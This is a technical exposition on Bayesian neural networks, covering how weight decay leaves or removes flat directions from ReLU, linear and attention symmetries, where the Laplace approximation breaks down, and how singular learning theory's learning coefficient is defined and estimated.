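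A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs has 78,400 weights in its first layer and 1,000 in its second. With λ = 25, the posterior average of the squared norm is 3,096 larger for the first layer than for the second, although the two norms are equal at the MAP solution. The data can change both averages but not the difference between them, so the difference is the same under the prior alone.

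The factor e^((p−q)s) also affects the λβ criterion. If the data sharply determine the norm product u and the directions of both vectors, the exact integral along the orbit is K_ν(λu), a Bessel function of higher order with ν = (p − q)/2. For large λu, its relative difference from the Gaussian value is about ((p − q)² − 1)/(8λu). With equal numbers of incoming and outgoing weights, the integral reduces to the earlier result. With 20 incoming and 10 outgoing weights, the Gaussian integral is too small, and the error is minor only when λu is well above 12.

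In practice the data leave many weights unconstrained, so the condition is less severe than the total numbers of weights imply. In MNIST, for example, some pixels at the edge are black in every training image. A weight attached to such a pixel keeps its prior distribution, which the Gaussian approximation describes exactly. The weight adds 1/λ to the average squared norm and one to the count p, so it drops out of the comparison. The relevant difference is therefore between the numbers of incoming and outgoing weights that the data constrain.

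The same derivation covers biases. Biases with the same prior as the weights count as incoming weights in both the norm and p. Biases with a flat prior, which corresponds to exempting them from weight decay, do not contribute to the norm but still count in p, provided the posterior can be normalized.

The identity constrains only average squared norms, so the distributions of individual weights can still differ widely between layers. Kobialka and colleagues drew 10 million posterior samples from 10,000 independent chains for a network with four hidden layers on an airfoil noise regression dataset. Weights in the middle layers had distributions close to the Gaussian prior, while those in the first and last layers had distributions that were highly concentrated or had several peaks. The researchers argue that biases disturb the pattern most in the first and last layers.

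## Flat directions that weight decay leaves in place

Weight decay removes the flat directions that ReLU rescaling causes in the loss. If it removed all others as well, every minimum of the regularized loss would be isolated, with no other minimum arbitrarily close to it. Participants in a 2023 online discussion of singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that studies models with degenerate minima, disagreed about whether it does. One had computed the Hessian at the minimum of a small tanh network with one hidden layer and found zero eigenvalues, which disappeared with an L2 penalty (weight decay). Because most networks are trained with weight decay, this participant asked whether the finding refuted results that depend on zero eigenvalues. Another replied that regularization tends to break the symmetries of an architecture, but that some degeneracies come from the function to be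 learned and survive regularization.

The tanh experiment does not fit this division. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that continuous rescaling does not preserve the function of a tanh network. The sign flips and permutations of a tanh layer are discrete, so they cannot produce a zero eigenvalue. The zero eigenvalues must therefore have come from redundant units or a shortage of data, and the penalty still removed them. For example, two tanh units with the same incoming weight affect the function only through the sum of their outgoing weights, a₁ + a₂. The data loss is flat along a line where this sum is constant, but the penalty term a₁² + a₂² has a single minimum on that line, at a₁ = a₂.

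Any flat direction of the data loss stays flat under weight decay if the squared norm is also constant along it. The Hessian of the regularized loss is H = n∇²L + λI, so it has a zero eigenvalue only where n∇²L has an eigenvalue of exactly −λ, meaning that the data loss curves downwards as much as the penalty curves upwards. A continuous symmetry that preserves the norm guarantees this at every minimum that the symmetry moves, whereas for an arbitrary function it would be an unlikely coincidence.

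### A separate coefficient for each weight

Bottman, Cooper and Lerario (2023), in *How Regularization Affects the Geometry of Loss Functions*, studied when a regularized loss is a Morse function. A Morse function is a smooth function whose Hessian is nonsingular at every critical point (where the gradient is zero). Its critical points are isolated.

Their positive result concerns a penalty with its own coefficient for each weight, ½Σᵢλᵢwᵢ². For any architecture with a smooth activation function and any smooth loss, adding this penalty gives a Morse function for a generic choice of the coefficients. The proof applies an earlier theorem of Lerario's about adding squares to smooth functions. Where no weight is zero, there is also a short argument. At a critical point n∂ᵢL + λᵢwᵢ = 0, so the weights determine the coefficients:

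λᵢ = −n∂ᵢL(w)/wᵢ.

The derivative of this map from weights to coefficients is the Hessian of the regularized loss with row i divided by −wᵢ, so if the Hessian is singular at a critical point, the derivative is too. By Sard's theorem, the values that a smooth map takes at points where its derivative is singular form a set of zero volume. For almost every choice of coefficients, the Hessian is therefore nonsingular at every critical point where all weights are nonzero. The proof needs an extra step for critical points where some weights are zero.

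The theorem puts no lower limit on the eigenvalues. Consider the linear network (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, with the same data as in the one-unit example (κ = 50,000 and β = 1). Let the prior precision be 25 for the first unit's weights and 25.25 for the second's. At the minimum, the second unit's weights are zero, and the smallest eigenvalue of H is the difference between the two precisions, 0.25. The Gaussian therefore has a standard deviation of 2 in that eigenvalue's direction, but the weights that fit the data at almost the same penalty lie near a circle of radius only 1.4. The Gaussian is thus a poor description of the posterior even though the minimum is isolated.

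### One coefficient for all weights

Bottman and colleagues prove that ordinary weight decay, which uses a single coefficient, leaves flat directions in place in linear networks. Their theorem concerns fully connected linear networks trained with squared error. Every hidden layer must have at least two units and be at least as wide as the input and the output, and no constant function can be a best linear fit to the data. Under these conditions, the global minima of the regularized loss form continuous families for any sufficiently small coefficient.

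The proof rotates a hidden layer. Let A be the layer's incoming weight matrix, with one row per unit, c its bias vector and B its outgoing matrix. For a rotation matrix R, replace A by RA, c by Rc and B by BRᵀ. Because the activation function is the identity, the layer's contribution is

BRᵀ(RAx + Rc) = B(Ax + c),

so the function stays the same. A rotation preserves lengths, so the sums of squares of the entries of A, c and B stay the same too. The regularized loss is therefore constant on the whole orbit.

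It remains to show that the orbit of a global minimum contains more than one point. A global minimum exists because the penalty grows without limit away from the origin. If A, c and B were all zero at a global minimum, the network would compute a constant. By assumption, some other linear function fits better, and if the weight decay coefficient is small enough, the better fit outweighs the extra penalty. At least one of A, c and B must therefore be nonzero at a global minimum, and small rotations move that minimum along a continuous curve of global minima.

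In the two-unit network with a shared precision of 25, the minima form a circle on which the vectors a and b are equal and have squared length 0.9995. Along the circle, n∇²L has eigenvalue −25 and the penalty adds 25, so the total curvature is zero and the exact Laplace approximation does not exist. The Gauss–Newton matrix has eigenvalue zero in that direction, so adding the prior gives 25 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The resulting Gaussian is well defined but covers only a small part of the circle.

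The same argument applies to the query and key matrices of an attention layer. For a head of width 64, rotations account for 2,016 of the 4,096 dimensions of the symmetry group. If both matrices have full rank and no positional encoding acts between them, weight decay leaves all 2,016 directions flat.

Bottman and colleagues conjecture that, for feedforward networks with smooth nonlinear activations and enough data, ordinary weight decay makes the loss a Morse function. The conjecture could not extend to every architecture with smooth activations, because attention layers keep their rotation symmetry under weight decay. Even where it holds, the smallest eigenvalues of the Hessian may be tiny. For example, tanh is almost linear for small inputs, so a tanh network with small weights nearly has the rotation symmetry of a linear network.

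### Splitting a ReLU unit

The results of Bottman and colleagues exclude ReLU, which has a kink at zero. For ReLU networks one can construct a flat family directly. Take a hidden unit with incoming weights v, including any bias, and outgoing weights w, and write ω = (v, w) for all of them together. Replace the unit by k copies with weights √ρ₁ω, …, √ρₖω, where the shares ρₘ are nonnegative and sum to 1. Copy m contributes

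√ρₘ w · ReLU(√ρₘ v·x) = ρₘ w · ReLU(v·x),

and the contributions add up to that of the original unit. The squared norm of copy m is ρₘ‖ω‖², so these also add up to the original value. The function and the penalty are the same for every choice of shares, which leaves k − 1 flat dimensions.

For example, a unit with a = b = 1 can be split into two units, the first with both weights equal to 0.8 and the second with both equal to 0.6. The shares are ρ₁ = 0.64 and ρ₂ = 0.36, so the products still add up to 1 and the squares to 2. As the shares vary, the pair (√ρ₁, √ρ₂) moves along a quarter of a circle. The path ends where either copy's weights reach zero, whereas in a linear network it continues around the full circle.

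Splitting a tanh unit generally changes the squared norm of its weights, because both copies must keep the full incoming weight b and only the outgoing weight c can be divided between them. If the copies split c equally, their total squared norm is 2b² + c²/2, compared with b² + c² for the original unit. With ReLU, the norm stays the same because each copy's incoming and outgoing weights shrink together.

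The flat family requires spare units. If a layer has one unit with nonzero weights and another whose weights are all zero, part of the first unit's contribution can move to the second without changing the regularized loss, so the minimum is not isolated. When all units are in use, the minimum is still not isolated if there are more units than training examples. Suppose a network with one hidden layer and one output is at a minimum of the regularized loss. Because the weights are balanced, the penalty is λ times the sum of the units' norm products. Each unit contributes its norm product times a fixed vector of n numbers to the predictions on the n training examples. More than n such vectors are linearly dependent, so the norm products can change together without altering any training prediction. The penalty is linear along this direction, and its slope must be zero at a minimum, since otherwise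 a step one way or the other would lower the loss. The regularized loss is therefore constant along the direction.

Therefore, in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, one output and more hidden units than training examples, a minimum can be isolated only if all its hidden units are dead. Unlike splitting, the second construction can change the function at inputs outside the training set, so the flat directions that weight decay leaves can affect predictions as well as how the same function is parameterized.

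### The posterior over redundant units

Kobialka and colleagues calculate the posterior distribution of the shares ρₘ. They assume a two-layer ReLU network with more units than the smallest network that fits the data exactly with minimum norm, and they fix which units are copies of which original unit. The posterior density is constant on the resulting set of minimum-norm weights, so the vector of square roots √ρₘ is uniformly distributed over the part of a sphere where all coordinates are nonnegative. The shares therefore follow a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution for fractions that sum to 1, with every concentration parameter equal to ½. With two copies, one carries more than 90% of the total in 41% of draws.

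For a thin neighbourhood of the set, the paper derives a larger concentration, (p + 1)/2, where p is the number of inputs. The number of ways a copy can deviate sideways is proportional to its norm to the power p, which favours equal shares. With ten inputs, the probability that one of two copies has a share above 90% drops to about 0.1%.

That calculation lets every copy's angle change by the same amount. But the paper defines its neighbourhood by Euclidean distance, and a thin tube of constant radius has nearly the same cross-section everywhere, so the Dirichlet concentration would stay at ½. Linear networks support this smaller value. Their posterior is exactly symmetric under rotation, so with one output, the squared outgoing weights divided by their sum follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameter ½ for any number of inputs.

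Both laws describe the posterior only near the minimum-norm set, and in very redundant networks most draws lie far from it. For example, in the linear network with one input, 100 hidden units and a total slope fixed at 1, the squared norm of the 200-weight vector averages about 8.4 across draws when λ = 25, whereas the minimum is 2. Kobialka and colleagues call it plausible that the posterior places substantial mass near the set, but redundancy makes this less likely.

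Redundancy makes each individual weight's posterior resemble its prior. In the same linear network, each weight has a posterior standard deviation of about 0.7 with two hidden units and 0.205 with 100, compared with 0.2 under the prior. The data still show up in the correlation between a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. Their covariance is exactly 1/M for M units, so the M covariances add up to the slope. Their correlation is 0.24 with 100 units and only 0.025 with 1,000.

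For general networks, the paper explains the resemblance through the Gauss–Newton Laplace approximation, which keeps the prior's variance in directions that do not change the training outputs to first order. At an exact MAP solution, the approximation also keeps the prior's mean of zero in those directions, because the condition n∇L(ŵ) = −λŵ makes ŵ a combination of output gradients, which have no component there. These results describe the approximation and may not hold for the exact posterior. In the two-unit linear network, the approximation gives a standard deviation of 0.2 along the circle, while the exact posterior is spread over the whole circle.

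The experiments by Kobialka and colleagues agree with the general picture. Besides the 10 million samples on airfoil data, they drew 8 million samples from 8,000 chains for a network with four hidden layers on the ionosphere dataset, a radar classification task. On a concrete-strength regression task, they compared a small and a large network with similar predictive performance. The distributions of individual weights kept separate peaks in the small network, but were smooth and close to the prior in the large one when pooled over 20 chains. Even in a larger network, the covariance matrix of the weights retained a complex structure, so the posterior still reflected the data although the distributions of individual weights resembled the prior.

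They also looked for redundancy directly in networks with one hidden layer. They grouped units with similar activations and tested whether some combination of those activations was constant over all training examples. When such a combination exists, the outgoing weights can change without affecting the training predictions, provided the output bias absorbs any constant. These combinations became more common as the networks grew and appeared in nearly every posterior sample. The test detects flat directions of the data loss, some of which weight decay would remove.

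The large sample counts are limited evidence of movement along flat directions. Both large runs average 1,000 samples per chain, and a pooled distribution can look smooth because the chains differ from one another, even if no single chain moved far. According to the paper, a single chain is unlikely to change which units are copies of which, and a full description of the posterior would have to average over all such assignments. Prediction appears to require less, since the predictive score levelled off after about 10 to 20 chains on the airfoil data and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images.

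### Dead units and identical units

Spare units are common partly because weight decay creates them. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2024) derives this from reflections of the weights that leave the data loss unchanged. The mirror can be a plane or a set of lower dimension. The midpoint between a weight vector and its reflection lies on the mirror and has a smaller norm, so its weight decay penalty is lower. A strong enough penalty moves every minimum onto the mirror.

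Along a line that crosses the mirror at a right angle, the data loss is symmetric about the crossing, so its slope there is zero. If the curvature of the mean loss is never below −C, a weight-decay coefficient μ above C makes the regularized loss convex along the line, with its minimum on the mirror. Once the weights are on the mirror, symmetry keeps them there, because the gradient for every example is then parallel to the mirror. Ziyin shows that noise from small batches can attract the weights to the mirror even without weight decay.

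What the weights on the mirror look like depends on the symmetry:

- Flipping the signs of all of a tanh unit's weights fixes only the dead unit, whose weights are all zero.
- Exchanging two units fixes the weights at which the two are identical. Replacing both by their average lowers the squared norm by half the squared distance between them.
- Rotations contain many reflections, and these favour matrices of low rank.

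Weight decay can set all of a ReLU unit's weights to zero, even though flipping their signs is not a symmetry of the unit. In the one-unit example, this happens only for slopes up to λ/κ = 0.0005, so weight decay with an ordinary coefficient eliminates only units that the data barely support.

For ReLU networks, the penalty must also be stronger than usual before making units identical lowers the regularized loss. Replacing the weights of the two copies, 0.8 and 0.6, with their average, 0.7, reduces the squared norm from 2 to 1.96, which lowers the penalty by 0.5. But it also reduces the total product from 1 to 0.98, which raises the data loss by about 10. At this coefficient, weight decay favors neither equal nor unequal shares, because the regularized loss is constant along the whole family.

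Ziyin trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and compared the activations of units in the layer before the output. The units often formed blocks with highly correlated activations when trained with weight decay, but rarely without it. These blocks are evidence that units are redundant, but they don't show that the units are identical, because two ReLU units are also perfectly correlated when their incoming weights are positive multiples of each other. The blocks therefore fit unequal splitting just as well.

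Ziyin wants to remove these symmetries because, when a network trains on a sequence of tasks, weights stuck on a mirror limit what it can still learn. One proposed remedy is to add a small random offset mᵢ, fixed before training, to each affected weight wᵢ. The network computes with θᵢ = wᵢ + mᵢ, while weight decay still acts on wᵢ. Another is to add noise to the gradients. Ziyin tested the remedies on linear regression with an artificially added rescaling symmetry and did not study posterior approximations.

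In Bayesian terms, the offsets move the centre of the prior from zero to m. Expanding the penalty ½λ‖θ − m‖² gives the usual penalty plus the linear term −λm·θ and a constant. The critical points are the solutions of ∇V(θ) = λm, where V is the regularized loss without offsets. For smooth activations, Sard's theorem again implies that, for almost every m, the Hessian is nonsingular at every critical point. With random offsets, a single coefficient is therefore enough to obtain the nonsingular Hessians that Bottman and colleagues proved for separate coefficients.

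Small offsets, like small differences between coefficients, can isolate the minimum without concentrating the posterior. On the circle of minima in the two-unit linear network, an offset whose component in the plane of the circle has length 0.01 changes the regularized loss by at most 0.7, so the posterior still extends around the whole circle. The posterior concentrates only if the component is much longer than 1/(λr), which is about 0.03 for λ = 25 and a radius r of 1.4.

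### ReLU networks with only rescaling and permutation

Splitting requires redundant units, but a ReLU network without them may still have symmetries other than rescaling and permutation, which are called hidden symmetries. The network's weights are identifiable if every other weight setting with the same function differs from them only by rescaling and permutation. For identifiable weights, weight decay selects one balanced point on the rescaling orbit, and only its finitely many permuted copies have the same function and norm.

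Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, proved that identifiable weights fill a positive volume of weight space whenever no layer is narrower than the input. They also describe how hidden symmetries arise elsewhere. If a unit in a later layer is inactive for every input, small changes to its incoming weights have no effect. If two units in consecutive layers are never active together, the weight between them is free to vary.

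Weight decay removes the flat direction at a minimum in both of these cases, because the penalty pulls a free weight towards zero until it reaches zero or the function begins to change. A count of hidden symmetries therefore overstates the number of flat directions in the regularized loss. Grigsby and colleagues estimated from random initializations that the probability that a network has no hidden symmetry falls towards zero with depth and rises towards one as the width and the input dimension grow together. These estimates do not cover trained networks.

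Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, removed most of the restrictions on architecture by proving that identifiable weights fill a region of positive volume whenever the input and every hidden layer have width at least two. The maximum number of independent ways that small weight changes can alter the function is therefore the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units. For a network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs, that is 79,510 − 100 = 79,410. It is not yet known how much of weight space the identifiable region occupies.

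The same paper shows that removing all redundant units does not guarantee identifiability. It constructs regions of positive volume where no smaller network obtained by removing units computes the same function, yet a continuous hidden symmetry remains. The construction needs at least two hidden layers, with at least four units in the last one and at least two in every other layer, including the input and output. Two units in the last hidden layer have only positive incoming weights and biases. Their inputs are ReLU outputs, which cannot be negative, so both units are always active and act linearly. Multiplying these weights and biases by any invertible 2 × 2 matrix close to the identity can therefore be undone in the outgoing weights. Such matrices form a four-dimensional set, and two of those dimensions correspond to rescaling the two units.

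Weight decay removes three of the four flat dimensions at a minimum of this kind. The fourth is rotation, which preserves the norm of the weights, as in a linear network. A flat direction can therefore remain under weight decay even when the network needs all of its units.

The regularized loss depends on the network's predictions only at the training examples. If two units in the same layer are active on exactly the same training examples, and no example lies exactly at either unit's threshold, a small rotation of the pair leaves every training prediction and the norm unchanged. In a network with one hidden layer and one output, the incoming weights of two such units must be parallel at a minimum, which is the case of splitting. With several outputs, the units can have different incoming directions, and the rotation may change predictions on new inputs. Comparing the activation patterns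 of units within each layer is therefore a simple way to find some of the flat directions that weight decay leaves, but not all of them.

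## Why a positive definite Hessian is not enough

Pal and Rai point out that the Laplace approximation is finite when weight decay leaves no flat directions, even if the data loss has a degenerate minimum. But the Hessian describes the loss only very close to the minimum, and the posterior may extend far beyond that region.

### A unit with nothing to learn

Take the linear unit with output abx again, let a and b have either sign, and suppose the least-squares slope β is zero. The regularized loss is

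V(a, b) = ½κa²b² + ½λ(a² + b²).

Its only minimum is at a = b = 0. The data term is of fourth order there, so its second derivatives are zero and H = λI. The Gauss–Newton approximation gives the same matrix, because the output's derivatives, bx and ax, are zero at the origin. The Laplace approximation is therefore identical to the prior, and the ratio of its evidence estimate to the likelihood of a perfect fit is exactly 1 for any number of examples.

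The exact evidence, relative to the same perfect fit, is the average of exp(−½κa²b²) over the prior. For a given a, the integral over b is Gaussian with precision λ + κa². The remaining integral over a depends only on c = κ/λ²:

Z = exp(1/(4c)) K₀(1/(4c)) / √(2πc).

Under the prior, the product ab has standard deviation 1/λ, which is √c times the width of about 1/√κ to which the data determine it. If c is small, the data add little to the prior and the Laplace approximation is accurate. As c grows, Laplace increasingly overestimates the evidence, by a factor of about 1.3 at c = 1, 23 at c = 10⁴ and 164 at c = 10⁶.

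The posterior is shaped like a cross because the product of the weights must be near zero, which requires one weight to be small but allows the other to be large. With λ = 25 and κ = 50,000, the data reduce the standard deviation of b to 0.022 when a is 0.2, one prior standard deviation from zero. The Laplace approximation still gives b a standard deviation of 0.2, so it places much of its probability between the arms of the cross, where the network fits badly. Balancing the weights before computing the curvature does not help, because rescaling does not move the origin.

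According to *On the Convergence of the Laplace Approximation* (2019), when the limiting Hessian is singular, the approximation can converge to the posterior only if a particular marginal of the posterior is Gaussian. A Gaussian prior meets this requirement for a weight that does not affect the likelihood. Here both weights affect the likelihood, and the marginal density of a is proportional to exp(−λa²/2)/√(λ + κa²). This density is not Gaussian, since it has a narrow peak at zero and broad shoulders.

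The Laplace approximation's error is smaller with a ReLU unit and positive inputs, because the output is zero for every negative b. Half of the prior therefore fits the data perfectly, and the exact evidence is (1 + Z)/2. Adding linear units makes the error larger. With 100 linear units feeding one output and c = 80, the exact evidence is about 0.011, compared with 0.26 for a single unit, while Laplace still gives 1.

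*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei et al., 2020) tests small networks that end in a product of two weight matrices, the matrix version of ab. The researchers held the earlier layers fixed and approximated the posterior over either the last two layers, which had 18 weights, or the last layer alone. In both cases, the Laplace approximation had prediction errors at least ten times those of the other methods, which included Monte Carlo sampling. The researchers had expected Laplace to work for the last layer alone, where the output is linear in the weights. Its failure there suggests that degeneracy may not explain the whole gap.

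### Fixed prior precision and fixed weight decay

More data can make the error larger or smaller, depending on what happens to the prior. Let κ = n, as in the one-unit example. With λ fixed, c = n/λ² grows with n. With a fixed weight-decay coefficient μ, λ = nμ and c = 1/(nμ²), which shrinks. The two conventions agree at n = 50,000 if λ = 25 and μ = 0.0005, and then separate:

| Examples n | Exact evidence, λ fixed at 25 | Exact evidence, μ fixed at 0.0005 | Laplace |
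|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 5 million | 0.047 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 500 million | 0.0067 | 0.996 | 1 |

With μ fixed, the regularized loss per example has the same unique minimum and positive definite Hessian at every n, so Katsevich's conditions hold and the Laplace approximation becomes accurate as n grows. For this, n must be far larger than 1/μ², which is four million here. For an image dataset of ordinary size, c is 80 and the approximation is off by a factor of nearly four.

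*Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) calls the Laplace approximation "egregiously inappropriate" for neural networks. That description is fair for the middle column, where the error grows without limit, but too strong for the column with fixed μ. Whether the approximation is appropriate depends on whether the quadratic penalty confines the weights more tightly than the higher-order terms of the data loss do.

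### The slope at which weight decay switches a unit off

For a nonzero slope β, the Hessian of the regularized loss at the origin has λ on the diagonal and −κβ off it. Its eigenvalues are λ − κβ in the direction (1, 1) and λ + κβ in the direction (1, −1). Both are positive when 0 < β < λ/κ, the range in which weight decay switches the unit off. When β > λ/κ, the origin is a saddle point between two balanced minima. At β = λ/κ, the Hessian is singular, but the origin is still the unique minimum.

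Let s be the distance from the origin along (1, 1). Then

V = constant + ½(λ − κβ)s² + κs⁴/8.

At the threshold the curvature is zero and only the fourth-order term remains. That term keeps the posterior normalizable, but the Laplace approximation ignores it and gives infinite evidence. Just below the threshold the Laplace evidence is finite but impossibly large. With λ = 25 and κ = 50,000, the threshold is β = 0.0005. At β = 0.00049 the Laplace evidence is about 5 times that of a perfect fit, which no model can exceed. The exact ratio is about 0.26. The Gauss–Newton matrix avoids the infinity because it contains only the prior term at the origin, but it gives a ratio of about 0.99.

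The Gaussian approximation also fails near the threshold. The fourth-order term is negligible only if β differs from the threshold λ/κ by many times 1/√κ, the standard error of the least-squares slope. In this example the standard error is 0.0045, nine times the threshold. The Gaussian therefore fails for every unit whose contribution the data cannot clearly distinguish from zero.

*Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022) treats the threshold as a phase transition. With one hidden layer, the size of the solution grows continuously from zero as weight decay falls below a critical value. Deeper networks behave differently. In a chain of three weights, the output a₁a₂a₃x is third order in the weights, so the Hessian at the origin is λI for every β, and the origin is always a local minimum. As λ falls, a second minimum appears at nonzero weights, and at some lower λ its regularized loss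 drops below that of the origin.

*Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) finds this pattern in deep linear networks. As regularization weakens, the network abruptly learns the singular values of the input–output correlation matrix one at a time, from largest to smallest. Near each transition, the Hessian can be positive definite at both minima while the posterior splits its probability between them, so a Gaussian centered on one minimum misses the probability around the other. Training may also stay at the worse minimum, because noise rarely carries the weights over the barrier between the two.

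### Watanabe's formula for the evidence

Sumio Watanabe, who founded singular learning theory, replaced the quadratic expansion with a measure of volume. Let K(w) be the amount by which the expected loss on new data exceeds its minimum, and let Vol(ε) be the prior probability of weights with K(w) < ε. As ε goes to zero,

Vol(ε) ≈ C ε^ℓ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant C. The exponent ℓ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. If K is a sum of d squares, the set K < ε is an ellipsoid whose radii are proportional to √ε, so ℓ = d/2 and m = 1. A smaller ℓ means that more weights fit almost as well as the best ones.

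The evidence depends on this volume because

∫ exp(−nK(w)) p(w) dw = ∫ n exp(−nε) Vol(ε) dε.

The factor n·exp(−nε) averages Vol over values of ε near 1/n, so the integral is proportional to n^(−ℓ)(log n)^(m−1) for large n. With real data the training loss fluctuates around its expectation, but Watanabe proved that this adds only a bounded random term. In the notation used here, his review *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) gives

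−log p(D) = nL(w₀) + ℓ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term,

where L is the mean training loss and w₀ minimizes the expected loss. The terms ℓ log n − (m − 1) log log n take the place of (d/2) log n in the Bayesian information criterion.

For the unit abx with β > 0 and a fixed prior, K = ½(ab − β)². The weights with K < ε form a strip along the curve ab = β whose width is proportional to √ε, so ℓ = ½ and m = 1. When β = 0, the condition K < ε becomes |ab| < √(2ε). In the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the region |ab| < δ has area 4δ(1 + log(1/δ)). Setting δ = √(2ε) gives a volume proportional to √ε·log(1/ε) at leading order, so ℓ = ½ and m = 2.

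The logarithm comes from the arms of the cross. At distance |a| from the centre, an arm has width proportional to 1/|a|, so each tenfold range of distances contains the same area, and the number of such ranges grows with log n. The exact solution contains the same logarithm. For large c, Z is close to (log 8c − 0.577)/√(2πc), and the numerator grows like log n when λ is fixed.

The formula describes growth, and at realistic n the bounded term matters. With λ = 1 and κ = n, the values of −log Z for β = 0 are:

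| Examples n | Exact | ½ log n − log log n | ½ log n | BIC, log n | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 3.15 | 2.38 | 4.61 | 9.21 | 0 |
| 10⁶ | 5.10 | 4.28 | 6.91 | 13.82 | 0 |

Watanabe's two terms differ from the exact value by about 0.8, and this gap approaches 0.92. The error of ½ log n alone grows, but only as fast as log log n. The Bayesian information criterion and the Laplace approximation have errors of opposite sign, and both grow in size like log n.

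In larger networks ℓ can be far below d/2. A linear network with one input, one output and 100 hidden units has 200 weights, but together they only set the slope of a line, so ℓ is ½. At n = 50,000 the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion is 1,082, whereas ℓ log n is 5.4. Murfet and colleagues argue that the criterion would almost never select a deep network because of this large penalty, and that rejecting deep networks on this basis is a mathematical error because the criterion's derivation assumes a regular model.

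### Why counting zero eigenvalues fails

Murfet and colleagues show that if K is a sum of d′ squares in suitable local coordinates near every minimum, then ℓ = d′/2. Under this condition, we can find ℓ by counting the nonzero eigenvalues of the data loss's Hessian and halving the result. The curve ab = β with β > 0 satisfies the condition, with d′ = 1.

At β = 0, the eigenvalue count depends on the minimum at which the Hessian is evaluated. At a = 1 and b = 0, the Hessian has one nonzero eigenvalue, so the count gives ½. At the origin, both eigenvalues are zero, so the count gives 0, the value for two unconstrained weights. The data do constrain them, because a and b cannot both be nonzero at a minimum. The true coefficient is ½ at both points, and the multiplicity is 2 only at the origin.

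Counting the dimensions of the set of minima can also fail. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) gives the example K = w₁²w₂⁴. Its minima form the same cross, with one direction leading out of each arm, so the dimension count gives a learning coefficient of ½. But the loss rises only as the fourth power of w₂ as w₂ moves away from zero, and the true coefficient at the origin is ¼.

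The general method uses the zeta function, ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z p(w) dw, which becomes infinite at certain negative values of z, called poles. The pole closest to zero is at −ℓ and has order m. For K = a²b² on the unit square with a uniform prior, the integral is 1/(2z + 1)², which has a double pole at −½. For w₁²w₂⁴ it is 1/((2z + 1)(4z + 1)), whose pole closest to zero is at −¼ and is simple. When K is not already a product of powers like these, one first has to change variables until it has this product form, which is rarely possible by hand for a neural network.

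In Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet distinguishes generic symmetries, such as ReLU rescaling, from degeneracies that vary across weight space. He says the theory would be a technicality if there were only generic symmetries. When degeneracy varies, a more degenerate solution (one with smaller ℓ) may hold most of the posterior probability at small n despite having higher loss. It may then lose that probability as n increases, because the loss term grows like n and the ℓ term only like log n.

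The formula assumes a fixed prior, but ordinary weight decay with fixed μ corresponds to a prior that tightens with n. The volume law then applies to the regularized loss per example, and the learning coefficient of the data loss alone no longer gives the log n term. If ℓᵣ is the exponent for the regularized loss, the logarithmic part of −log p(D) is (ℓᵣ − d/2) log n, where −(d/2) log n comes from the prior's normalizing constant. This part vanishes at an isolated minimum with a positive definite Hessian, where ℓᵣ = d/2. On the circle of minima in the two-unit linear network, d is 4 and ℓᵣ is 3/2, so the flat direction raises the log evidence by ½ log n. At the threshold β = λ/κ, the fourth-order direction contributes ¼ to ℓᵣ instead of ½.

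The theory also assumes that the log-likelihood ratio is an analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series represents it near every point. ReLU networks generally violate this assumption because the ReLU function has a kink at zero. Lau and colleagues describe the standard assumptions as sufficient but not always necessary.

### Estimating the coefficient near a trained network

The architecture alone doesn't determine ℓ, because ℓ also depends on the unknown distribution that generates the data. Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) gives a way to estimate the evidence without knowing that distribution. When the likelihood is raised to a power t, minus the log of the resulting evidence, F(t), is ntL(w₀) + ℓ log(nt) to leading order. The derivative of F with respect to t is the average of nL(w) over the tempered posterior, which uses the likelihood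 to the power t. To leading order, this derivative is nL(w₀) + ℓ/t, which equals the leading part of −log p(D) when t = 1/log n, so a single sampler run at that t is enough to estimate the evidence.

However, the average does not account for the multiplicity m. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) shows that the average lacks the log log n term, so it overestimates −log p(D) when m is greater than 1.

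Lau and colleagues turned this into a local estimate. A local learning coefficient measures how volume scales near one minimum w*, and the smallest value among the global minima is the coefficient in Watanabe's formula. Write n′ = n/log n. The estimator draws weights from a density proportional to

exp(−n′L(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

and computes n′ times the average increase of L over L(w*). The second term in the exponent is a localizing Gaussian with precision γ, which replaces the prior and keeps the draws near w*. In practice the sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which takes gradient steps on small batches and adds Gaussian noise to every weight.

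For a quadratic loss with curvatures kᵢ, the average has a closed form, which Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, relate to MacKay's effective number of parameters:

estimate = ½ Σᵢ n′kᵢ/(n′kᵢ + γ).

This is half the effective dimension p_eff, with γ in place of λ and n′ in place of n. A direction counts as determined only if its curvature exceeds γ/n′, so which directions count depends on γ.

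The dependence is stronger at a singular point. For the unit abx with β = 0 and w* at the origin, the localizing Gaussian plays the role of the prior, and the exact formula for Z gives the estimate with c = n′/γ². At n = one million, n′ is about 72,000, and the true coefficient is 0.5:

| Localizing precision γ | Estimate of ℓ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |

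A large γ keeps the draws so close to the origin that they never reach the region where the fourth-order term matters, and the estimate approaches zero, the wrong value obtained from the Hessian. Even with γ = 1, the estimate is 16% too low, because the error shrinks only like 1/log n. This problem does not occur at a = b = 1 with β = 1, where the estimate is still 0.497 at γ = 1,000.

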